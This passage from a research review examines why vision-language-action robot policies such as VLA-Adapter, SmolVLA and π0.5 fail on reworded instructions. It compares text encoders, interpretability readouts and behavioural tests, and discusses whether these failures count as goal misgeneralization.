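Changes in the camera image also can't explain errors at the start of an episode, when the view is nearly the same as at the start of every demonstration. In about a third of cases, VLA-Adapter's opening action already resembles the one for the wrong task. The image may make an existing error worse. A robot that sets off in the wrong direction soon sees unfamiliar views, and in the normal policy those views alter the instruction vectors too. A fixed image would keep the new views from altering those vectors.

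### Replacing the text encoder

Yin and Zhang then redesigned VLA-Adapter so that the action policy gets the task from T5, a language model trained only on text. T5 stays frozen and never receives an image. Qwen still processes the camera image, but its instruction is always "perform the task", so it can't convey which task the user wants. A small trained layer converts T5's vectors to the right width, and every block of the action policy takes them as input alongside the image features and the robot's state.

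They trained this version only on the ten canonical instructions. It succeeded on 70.94% of LIBERO-Para episodes, up from 46.82%, and success on the canonical instructions stayed at 98%. The action policy started from random weights, as it does in the ordinary VLA-Adapter, so retraining alone doesn't account for the gain.

Adding T5 while Qwen still received the real instruction barely helped (47.31%). To find out why, Yin and Zhang gave one language route a rewording of the right task and the other a rewording of a different task. The table gives success at the right task over all 4,092 LIBERO-Para episodes.

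| Policy with both routes | Both routes correct | Wrong task to the original language route | Wrong task to T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.59% | 2.88% | 74.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 47.31% | 5.11% | 44.0% |
| SmolVLA | 13.49% | 2.25% | 3.23% |

VLA-Adapter depends on Qwen and makes little use of T5, so it gains little from T5's better handling of rewordings. The training loss doesn't favor T5, because both routes identify the task perfectly under canonical instructions.

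SmolVLA needs both routes to agree. Yin and Zhang attribute its 13.49% success rate to sending T5's vectors straight to the action head, which they think deprived the policy of a link between words and image. When they moved the vectors to an earlier point, success reached 49.12%, against 4.47% for the original policy. But they also changed the input to the policy's own language model, which received the real instruction in the 13.49% version and only "perform the task" in the 49.12% version. In VLA-Adapter, removing the original instruction was what made T5 useful, so the same could be true here.

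The successful SmolVLA design is also awkward for the theory that mixing is to blame. The vectors $h$ at the positions of the neutral sentence collect information from T5's vectors $T$ through attention. Leaving out normalization, the step is

$$\tilde h=h+g\,\mathrm{MHA}(h,T,T)$$

where MHA is multi-head attention and $g$ is a trained gate. The vectors $\tilde h$ then pass through SmolVLM, SmolVLA's vision-language model, where they mix with the current image in the usual way. Success rose by almost 45 points with the mixing still in place.

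In π0.5, the redesign made little difference. Yin and Zhang kept the real instruction in PaliGemma, the policy's vision-language model, and added T5 as a supplement. Success on LIBERO-Para's reworded instructions rose from 73.60% to 75.59%, but canonical success fell from 93% to 91%. Doubling the training raised canonical success to 96% but left reworded success at 75.76%, so the gap between them was still 20 points, about the same as without T5. When T5 received the wrong task, reworded success was 74.0%, slightly above the 73.60% without T5.

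A small trial on a real two-armed robot used six tasks with five attempts at each. The ordinary VLA-Adapter never succeeded, even with canonical instructions, so none of its failures could be attributed to rewording. The redesigned policy succeeded in 50% of canonical attempts and 40% of reworded ones. The whole difference came from one task, picking up the leftmost cube, where successes fell from five to two.

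### Joint encoding or the wrong encoder?

To test separation more thoroughly, Yin and Zhang built ParaVLA, a new policy with 0.33 billion parameters. T5 encodes the instruction once per task, DINOv2 encodes the camera images, and only the action head combines their outputs. ParaVLA succeeded in 92% of episodes with canonical instructions and 91% with the ten handwritten rewordings.

That near-perfect robustness doesn't extend to harder rewordings. On LIBERO-Para, which replaces many of the nouns, ParaVLA scored 72.51%. π0.5 scored 73.60%, although it mixes text with image at every layer. Separating text from image is evidently not necessary to reach this level of robustness, though π0.5 is about ten times as large and has had far more robot training.

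Separating text from image isn't enough to prevent rewording failures either. When Yin and Zhang replaced ParaVLA's T5 with the decoder from SmolVLM and kept the rest of the architecture, success with the handwritten rewordings fell from 91% to 41%, while canonical success fell only to 85%. Mixing with the image can't explain the drop on rewordings, because both versions keep text and image apart.

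The table sorts their policies by encoder and by whether the instruction mixes with the image before it reaches the action head.

| Policy | Source of the task | Mixed with the image first? | Handwritten rewordings | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | SmolVLM | Yes | 7% | 4.5% |
| SmolVLA, redesigned | T5 | Yes | Not reported | 49.1% |
| ParaVLA with SmolVLM decoder | SmolVLM | No | 41% | Not reported |
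| ParaVLA | T5 | No | 91% | 72.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | Qwen | Yes | 56% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter, redesigned | T5 | No | 75% | 70.9% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma | Yes | 90% | 73.6% |

Moving from SmolVLM to T5 adds 45 to 50 points whether or not the policy mixes text with image early. With T5 as the text encoder, ParaVLA, which keeps text and image separate, beats SmolVLA, which mixes them, by 23 points, but the two policies also differ in their image encoders and action heads. VLA-Adapter's redesign changes both the encoder and the mixing. Only the fixed-image test changes the mixing alone, and it gained 15 points. On this evidence, the choice of text encoder matters more than joint encoding, though joint encoding probably also contributes to the failures.

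Yin and Zhang take the SmolVLM result as proof that vision-language models "inherently pollute language representations". If so, the damage comes from the encoder's earlier training on images rather than from mixing language with the image while the robot runs. But SmolVLM's decoder differs from T5 in other ways. For example, each word's vector in the decoder can draw only on the words before it, while T5's encoder reads the sentence in both directions. Testing a text-only decoder in SmolVLM's place would show whether the image training contributed to the damage.

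They also tried Qwen-VL, another vision-language model, in place of T5 in VLA-Adapter. They report 46.82% success, the same as for the unmodified policy and for a third version with extra parameters but no additional language model. Three policies are unlikely to all succeed in exactly 1,916 of 4,092 episodes unless the added parts did nothing. Their appendix describes testing these controls on 100 episodes, where T5 raised success on reworded instructions from 56% to 75% and the alternatives didn't help. The ranking therefore seems sound, but it is probably based on the smaller test.

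These results don't rule out a fault in the action head. Deleting the wording directions, as described earlier, fixed many failed episodes without changing the encoder. Training base OpenVLA on varied wording eliminated the performance drop from rewording on LIBERO-Spatial. The fault is a mismatch between an encoder whose output shifts with the wording and an action head that never learned to tolerate the shift.

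### Does narrow fine-tuning damage the encoder?

A competing explanation is that training causes the failures. A vision-language model learns from web data that "range" can mean a stove, and fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences then erases that knowledge. If so, freezing the model during fine-tuning should preserve the knowledge.

The π0.5 variant in which Kim and colleagues trained only the action expert tests this. Its frozen vision-language model came from the base checkpoint, which had not yet trained on LIBERO, and the expert trained for the same 30,000 steps as the full version. Success on LIBERO-Para was 39.1%, against 71.4% with full fine-tuning. Freezing did not reduce the loss from synonyms either. Replacing the object's noun with a synonym cut success by about 40% in relative terms in the frozen version and by 37% in the full version.

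The comparison counts against the idea that fine-tuning ruined a good encoder. But the frozen version's action expert also trained on a narrow set of sentences, and its input vectors had not been adapted to the task. The frozen version also does poorly on canonical instructions, so much of its shortfall is unrelated to wording. The pattern across types of rewording suggests a problem on the action side. For polite requests such as "could you turn on the stove?", the full version succeeded 80% of the time and the frozen version 27%. A model trained on web text should be able to process such a request easily. More likely, the question form shifted the vectors in a way that did not occur in the action expert's training.

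Kim and colleagues suggest that limited fine-tuning may degrade what the model learned in pretraining. Their comparison doesn't show that, and a control experiment by Yin and Zhang suggests the opposite. Yin and Zhang took π0.5's vision-language model after its LIBERO fine-tuning, attached a new action expert with random weights, and trained it on canonical instructions, apparently with the vision-language model frozen. This is the version that scored 73.60%. In both experiments only the action expert was trained, yet the version with the fine-tuned vision-language model did almost twice as well on rewordings. The amount of training doesn't explain the gap, since the weaker version processed more than twice as many training samples. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups used different tasks and different starting weights for the action expert.

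The same control shows that replacing the action expert alone has little effect on robustness. The released π0.5, with its original action expert, scored about the same (71.4%) in the tests by Kim and colleagues. This doesn't rule out a fault in the original expert, because the new one trained on the same few sentences and could have acquired the same weakness.

SmolVLA is more evidence against encoder damage as the cause. Yin and Zhang report that all 290 weight tensors in its text component stay frozen during fine-tuning, yet it has the worst LIBERO-Para score of any policy they tested. Its failures can't be due to fine-tuning erasing knowledge stored in those weights.

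Narrow training could still be the cause if the variety of a policy's whole training matters. Kim and colleagues list the robot data each policy was trained on before LIBERO. π0.5 had more than 10,000 hours and lost 26 points under rewording, while VLA-Adapter had none and lost 52. OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, with 970,000 and 290,000 recorded episodes, lost between 32 and 36. This order fits the explanation, but the policies also differ in size and design, and the number of hours or episodes doesn't show how many ways of phrasing a request the data contained.

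### Training for a decodable target

The mixing stage also has to connect the named object with a place in the image. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in world-action models, using instructions that changed the goal rather than only the wording.

They first compared OpenWAM, a model that mostly ignored changed instructions, with a copy trained on demonstrations in which the same scene came with different requests. In both models, they fitted linear probes to the image-patch vectors to distinguish patches of the requested object from patches of the other candidates. A probe without information about the instruction scores exactly 50% on average, because every patch that is correct under one instruction is wrong under the other. Averaged over 270 positions in the network, the probes scored 51.5% on the original model and 77.5% on the copy.

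The near-perfect probes described earlier decode the object's name from the instruction tokens. A policy can evidently encode the word "milk" in those tokens while barely marking the milk in its representation of the image.

Ji and colleagues then trained for decodability directly. They attached small linear readouts to three layers and penalized the model when a readout failed to outline the requested object:

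$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ is the model's usual flow-matching loss on the original demonstrations, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the outlining error. The alternative instructions came with outlines but no demonstrations. The readouts were discarded after 1,024 training steps, so they couldn't guide the robot during testing. The table shows success on LIBERO-CF, which assigns new goals to familiar LIBERO scenes, and on the original LIBERO tasks.

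| Policy | LIBERO-CF, before | LIBERO-CF, after | Original tasks, before | Original tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

The gains extended to scenes from which Ji and colleagues withheld every outline. OpenWAM still completed 49.6% of the new goals there. On a real robot whose demonstrations showed only a red button, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA went from no successes to ten out of ten when asked for a green or blue button.

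It is less clear whether decodability itself produced these gains. The outlines taught the models which object each instruction refers to, which the original demonstrations had not, and this could have improved both behaviour and decodability. Training the readouts on shuffled outlines would help separate the two explanations, but Ji and colleagues report no such control. Their simulation tests also lack a version trained for 1,024 more steps without the extra loss, though this matters less because more practice on the old demonstrations would hardly raise OpenWAM's success by 60 points.

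The correlation between probe scores and success is also weak. Across 36 instructions, controlling for which of two models was running, a probe score one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly triple the odds of success ($p=0.045$). Within each model, the correlation was positive but not statistically significant.

Direct edits give better evidence. For a scene with objects A and B, let $\Delta_A$ be the vector for A minus the vector for B when the instruction names A, and $\Delta_B$ the same difference when it names B. Ji and colleagues split these into a part $U$ that stays the same and a part $I$ that reverses with the instruction:

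$$\Delta_A=U+I,\qquad \Delta_B=U-I$$

To pick the right object both times, a linear readout $w$ needs $w^\top(U+I)>0$ and $w^\top(U-I)<0$. Both hold only if $w^\top I>|w^\top U|$, so training for decodability favours a larger $I$. In block 8 of OpenWAM, the average $I$ grew from 3.4 to 14.1 in held-out scenes and kept nearly the same direction (cosine 0.90), while $U$ shrank slightly.

Adding 32 times the value of $I$ to the requested object's patches in the untrained model raised completed goals from 5 to 70 out of 132, close to the 77 that the training achieved. The target's direction can control behaviour once it is strong enough. But the edit used the object's true outline at every new prediction, so it also gave the model the object's location. The experiment had no control that used a random vector of equal size, and adding some other large vector to a patch might attract the arm too.

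To locate the improvement more precisely, Ji and colleagues copied the trained model's first-frame vectors at block 8 into the original model and left the remaining 21 blocks untouched. In held-out scenes, this recovered 88% of the improvement in the opening movement towards the requested object. Transplants at blocks 3 and 4 recovered at most 1%. Most of the useful change therefore arises between blocks 4 and 8, and the original model's later blocks could use it without retraining.

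OpenWAM's text encoder is a variant of T5 that stayed frozen during training. A similar text-only encoder helped VLA-Adapter with rewordings, but OpenWAM shows that such an encoder doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow a changed goal. The weak point in OpenWAM was the link between the words and the image.

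## Is the policy unable to do the task, or pursuing a different one?

A robot told to "switch the stove on" may leave it off because it cannot act on the instruction, or because it is competently doing a different task. Its behaviour and its internal vectors each provide part of the evidence, and the table combines them into four verdicts.

| Internal evidence | What the robot does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
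| No readout finds the intended goal | Moves incoherently | Capability failure in the encoder |
| The goal is decodable, and removing the wording directions repairs the episode | Fails in any way | The action head misreads the goal |
| The vectors match those of another task | Carries out that other task competently | The policy pursues a wrong goal |
| The policy has a good encoding from the start | Still fails | Failure of execution |

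A rewording failure hardly ever means that the policy is unable to do the task, because by definition the policy would have completed the episode under the canonical instruction. A robot that can't turn the knob fails with both wordings. To conclude that the policy is unable, a test must also supply the canonical instruction's encoding from the start of the episode. In *RoboThink* (2026), an agent corrects a robot policy as it works. When the robot had already spent three action chunks on the wrong task, correcting the instruction led to the right task in only 7% of episodes. Making the robot first retrace its movements raised this to 91%, so the policy had the skill, but only from familiar positions.

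The same system can distinguish failures of interpretation from failures of execution without examining the policy's internals. Paraphrased instructions made the policy fail about half its episodes even when the arm didn't drift off course. Feedback about the movement corrected the drift but not the misunderstanding, while rewriting indirect requests as plain commands in the same step corrected both.

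Some cases fit two verdicts. In Jiang and colleagues' changed-goal tests, the probe results suggest a misreading, while the robot's behaviour suggests a wrong goal. Competence is also a matter of degree, since π0.5 failed in about a fifth of its attempts at the wrong task in those tests.

### Episodes in which the robot does another task

The most direct evidence of policies pursuing a wrong goal comes from Chen and colleagues. They changed the wording, goal or scene in 381 episodes of π0.5, and an annotator compared each video with the original behaviour, the requested behaviour and the other demonstrated tasks. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 264 episodes (69%), met the changed requirement at least approximately in 101, and moved incoherently in 16 (4%).

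What the robot did depended on which part of the instruction changed. These are the main results for LIBERO-Goal:

| Change to the instruction | Episodes | Original task | Another demonstrated task | Changed request | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Object to move | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Several of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |

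When several parts of the instruction changed, π0.5 usually switched to another task from its training. A policy that ignored language would have stayed with the original task throughout, so the instruction did influence which task π0.5 chose, even though it chose the wrong one.

A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the 381 videos and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them. But the "familiar" label also covers episodes that only approximately follow a demonstration, so it doesn't guarantee competence. The simulator's success check helps for the original task, which it registered as complete in 54 of the 117 episodes in the table, close to the annotator's count of 52. Chen and colleagues report no such check for the other demonstrated tasks, but an automatic comparison of paths matched the annotator's judgement of which task the robot was following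 in 87 of 99 familiar LIBERO-Goal episodes.

GR00T N1.7 followed familiar behaviour about as often (73%) as π0.5 but collapsed more, in 13% of all episodes and 27.5% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. The 4% collapse rate is therefore specific to π0.5.

To find out whether the wrong task was already present inside the network, Chen and colleagues took 45 LIBERO-Goal episodes in which π0.5 had carried out another demonstrated task. For each one, they ran the altered instruction and the ten canonical instructions on the same image. They collected the keys and values that the action tokens read from the backbone's last layer, joined them into one vector $\phi$ of length one, and ranked the canonical instructions by distance from the altered one:

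$$d(x,y)=1-\phi(x)^\top\phi(y)$$

The task that the robot executed ranked first in 34 of the 45 cases and in the top three in 43. Comparing only the words of the instructions put it first in 22. A control that mixed vectors from different scenes put it first in only 7, presumably because differences between the images outweighed differences between the instructions. The executed task ranked first in at least 60% of cases at every layer, so the result didn't depend on the choice of layer.

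In most of these cases, the backbone's output already resembled that of the wrong task before the action expert used it, which places the error in the interpretation of the instruction, not in the movement. But the researchers chose the 45 episodes because the robot had done another demonstrated task, and the method always returns one of the ten tasks as the nearest. It would return one even for a collapsed episode, so the readout alone can't distinguish a wrong goal from no goal.

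### Instructions as keys to stored trajectories

Chen and colleagues describe this behaviour with an idealized policy that uses the instruction as a key. If $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{10}$ are the training instructions, the policy finds the one nearest to the new instruction $\ell$ and produces the movements that go with it:

$$k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d_\ell\big(f_\ell(\ell),f_\ell(\ell_j)\big),\qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big)$$

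Here $f_\ell$ turns a sentence into a vector and $d_\ell$ measures the distance between vectors. The scene $s$ appears only on the left because it plays no part in the choice. If "switch the stove on" is nearest to "turn on the stove", the robot turns the stove on. If it is nearest to "put the bowl on the stove", the robot moves the bowl, and may do that task well.

The training objective permits this solution. Let $u$ be the direction from random noise to the demonstrated action, which a flow-matching policy learns to predict from the partly noised action $a_t$. The best prediction is an average over the training data, and replacing the scene and the sentence with the key hardly changes it:

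$$\mathbb{E}[u\mid s,\ell,a_t,t]\approx\mathbb{E}[u\mid k(\ell),a_t,t]$$

The approximation holds when every demonstration of an instruction follows nearly the same path, as in LIBERO. A policy that looks up the path then achieves almost the same loss as one that works out what the instruction refers to, so training does not favor the second.

A lookup policy should handle mild rewordings well and changed scenes badly. Results on a real UR5e arm fit this pattern: π0.5 trained on a single layout succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with a reworded instruction but in 3 of 40 with the objects in new positions. However, the lookup model doesn't specify $f_\ell$ or $d_\ell$, so someone could choose them after seeing the results to explain almost any mistake that matches a demonstrated task. The readout is a fairer test because it takes the distances from the policy itself.

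π0.5 also isn't a literal lookup, since it can follow an object that has moved. Chen and colleagues use the term "retrieval-like" for the match with a demonstrated behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism behind it.

Counting shared words matches nine of Yin and Zhang's ten handwritten rewordings to the right canonical sentence, yet VLA-Adapter completes only 56% of episodes with these rewordings. If the policy works by lookup and competently performs what it retrieves, the awkward implication is that its internal distances match rewordings to canonical sentences less reliably than counting shared words does.

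### The missing experiment on rewordings

These rates can't be read as rates for rewordings. In 291 of the 381 episodes, the familiar behaviour couldn't meet the changed requirement, and it occurred in 87% of those episodes. Of the other 90, 30 kept the canonical instruction and moved the object by 10 cm, while 60 reworded the description of the object's location and moved the object to match. In those 60, the closest to a rewording test, π0.5 followed the instruction in 47 episodes and showed another familiar behaviour in 8.

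Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, come closer to answering this question using behavioural evidence. They trained a policy on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with instructions in English and machine-written Greek. At the end of each episode, they ran the success checks for all ten tasks, so they could distinguish a failed attempt from completion of the wrong task.

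The policy failed in about half of 100 episodes with Greek instructions, and in 82% of those failures (42 episodes) the robot completed a different task. None of the failures with English instructions ended that way, but the policy succeeded about 96% of the time in English, so 100 episodes would contain only about four failures. Kirouane and colleagues conclude that the Greek failures come from poor comprehension rather than poor motor skill.

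The paper cites as further support a control that gave the robot another task's Greek instruction, where 79% of failures also ended with a different task complete. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a robot that correctly obeyed the substituted instruction would also complete a different task from the one being scored.

One task, "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", accounted for 29 of the 42 diversions under correct Greek instructions. The policy could be defaulting to this task when it fails to process the sentence, or the task could be the nearest match for several badly encoded sentences. Some of the mistakes preserved part of the request. When told in Greek to put the wine bottle on the cabinet, the robot put the bowl there eight times.

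The Greek sentences were also in the training data, so they weren't rewordings in the strict sense. Kirouane and colleagues also tested English rewordings, including "switch the stove on", and the success rate fell by an average of 3.9 points across three training runs. Replacing nouns in seven of the ten instructions lowered it by 4.7 points. They report the ten success checks for only one of those runs, and not for the rewordings. They also didn't examine the policy's internal vectors.

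The missing experiment would combine the two methods on rewordings such as those in LIBERO-Para, episode by episode:

1. Save the vectors that enter the action head at the first frame, and rank the ten canonical instructions by their distance from the rewording on the same image.
2. At the end of the episode, run all ten success checks. For episodes that complete nothing, compare the path with demonstrations of all ten tasks.
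3. For each failure, record whether the nearest instruction is the intended one, the one the robot carried out, or neither.
4. Repeat the episode with the wording directions removed, estimating those directions from other tasks.

One pass through the 4,092 sentences would yield about 1,170 failures for π0.5 and 2,200 for VLA-Adapter at the success rates Kim and colleagues measured. Researchers would need the same readout on successful rewordings to see how often it is correct. They should also treat sentences with the same new noun as a group, because those failures probably share a cause.

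Arora and colleagues come close to this by comparing CoBoVLA's readable codes with the tasks it carried out. But CoBoVLA's action stage receives the task only through the code, so the result may not apply to policies such as π0.5.

### Is a retrieved trajectory a goal?

If the experiment found that "switch the stove on" produces the same internal state in π0.5 as "put the bowl on the plate", and that the robot then puts the bowl on the plate, it would still be debatable whether this is goal misgeneralization or a capability failure.

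The definition from Shah and colleagues, which doesn't require an internal goal, supports calling the failure goal misgeneralization, because the robot's behaviour fits another goal and the policy can do the intended task when given the canonical sentence. The failure closely parallels CoinRun, where reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end gave the same result in training levels. Here, "do the task the sentence describes" and "do the task with the nearest training sentence" give the same result for all ten training instructions. A rewording can make these two rules give different results, and the policy then competently follows the wrong one. On this view, the misgeneralization lies in how the policy interprets the instruction.

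Langosco and colleagues allow for such cases. They compare goal misgeneralization with supervised models that rely on unreliable features, and describe both as competent behaviour that works in training but fails elsewhere. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also extends the idea to model-free policies, which don't plan with an explicit model of the world.

The best argument on the other side is that a stored trajectory isn't aimed at its outcome. A recording that ends with the bowl on the plate fits the goal "put the bowl on the plate" and the goal "move the hand through these points" equally well. CoinRun agents gave better evidence of a goal because they steered around obstacles on the way to the wrong place. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another such case, in which agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting every key in levels where only half were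 useful. A robot that repeats a demonstrated path gives no comparable evidence. Its failure is one of capability, because it can't connect an unfamiliar sentence with the right task.

*RageVLA* (2026) shares the view of the behaviour that this argument depends on, claiming that LIBERO models "have learned to replay trajectories". Its evidence comes from changes to object positions and tasks, not from rewordings. The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues could support the same conclusion, because it compares agents that pursue a reward with policies that optimize nothing. A policy that replays trajectories belongs in the second group, provided the comparison gives enough weight to such policies.

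Part of the disagreement is about how to define capability, which no experiment can settle. Shah and colleagues treat a change of prompt as a small adjustment, so by their definition a policy that needs the canonical sentence is still capable of the task. Someone who counts understanding the user's own words as part of the task would say it isn't.

Whether the robot is directing its movements at an outcome is something researchers can test. In each of these tests, a rewording has already led the robot to the bowl task:

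| Change to the scene | If the robot pursues the outcome | If it replays a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl well outside its usual area | It goes to the bowl | It goes to the usual place |
| Take the bowl out of the gripper halfway | It goes back for the bowl | It continues with an empty gripper |
| Start with the bowl already on the plate | It leaves the bowl there | It goes through the motions anyway |

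The evidence so far comes from episodes with canonical instructions, and it doesn't fit fully in either column. π0.5 followed objects that moved by 10 cm. But when Chen and colleagues swapped the named object with another, the robot kept to its original behaviour in 25 of 30 episodes, picking up whatever was in the usual place. It seems to pursue whatever object is near that place, rather than replaying a fixed motion or pursuing a particular object. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says more generally that researchers can't yet show conclusively that such systems have learned a goal, and often can't tell the two kinds of failure apart.

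How the policy responds to more training is another clue, since a wrong goal may persist despite measures that usually improve generalization. Chen and colleagues found that success with exchanged positions or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below normal even with four times as many demonstrations of the original kind. When they added demonstrations in mirrored or shifted scenes, where the same instruction requires a different movement, average success with exchanged positions rose from 36% to 59% in a matched comparison.

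The new demonstrations helped only when the instruction named a new destination. In that case, the official π0.5 still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 episodes, and the version trained on the new demonstrations did so in 3. When the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl, the only object that this group's training instructions had asked for. More practice on the same demonstrations therefore didn't help, while examples that separated the two rules did. The same pattern would appear if the policy had been pursuing the wrong goal or if it had lacked an ability that the original demonstrations never taught.

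### Verdicts for three policies

The verdicts in the next table apply only to reworded instructions. "Supported" means someone has made the deciding observation on rewordings. "Partial" means the evidence points that way but has another possible explanation or comes from changed-goal instructions.

| Verdict | VLA-Adapter | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the goal | Untested | Partial | Untested |
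| The action head misreads the goal | Supported | Partial | Untested |
| The policy pursues another task | Untested | Untested | Partial |

The table omits execution because the canonical runs already test it. On Yin and Zhang's ten tasks, the three policies succeed in 92% to 96% of episodes with canonical instructions. In Kim and colleagues' test, π0.5 stayed near the right path but failed in 2.4% of reworded episodes and the same share of canonical episodes.

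For VLA-Adapter, the support comes from removing the wording directions, in a test with only 20 episodes and mostly familiar nouns. We don't know whether the encoder loses the goal when "range" replaces "stove", or what the robot does in the failed episodes. VLA-Adapter's failures on a real robot don't help answer this, because Yin and Zhang found that it made the same movement there whatever the instruction.

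SmolVLA's opening actions often match the intended task even when it fails, which suggests a misreading. But we would expect the large gain from T5's encoding if SmolVLA's own encoder lost the goal or shifted it badly. SmolVLA's failures probably aren't all cases of competently doing another task. In the LIBERO-Para comparison, it completed 72% of canonical episodes, so a policy with the same skill that picked one of the ten tasks at random would succeed about 7% of the time. With rewordings, SmolVLA succeeded only 4.5% of the time.

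The argument that π0.5 pursues a wrong goal is based on its behavior under the changed instructions that Chen and colleagues used. We can infer little about its failures from the close match between its actions under reworded and canonical instructions, because that match comes from rewordings with which π0.5 usually succeeds. Nobody has yet run the readout on its failures in LIBERO-Para.
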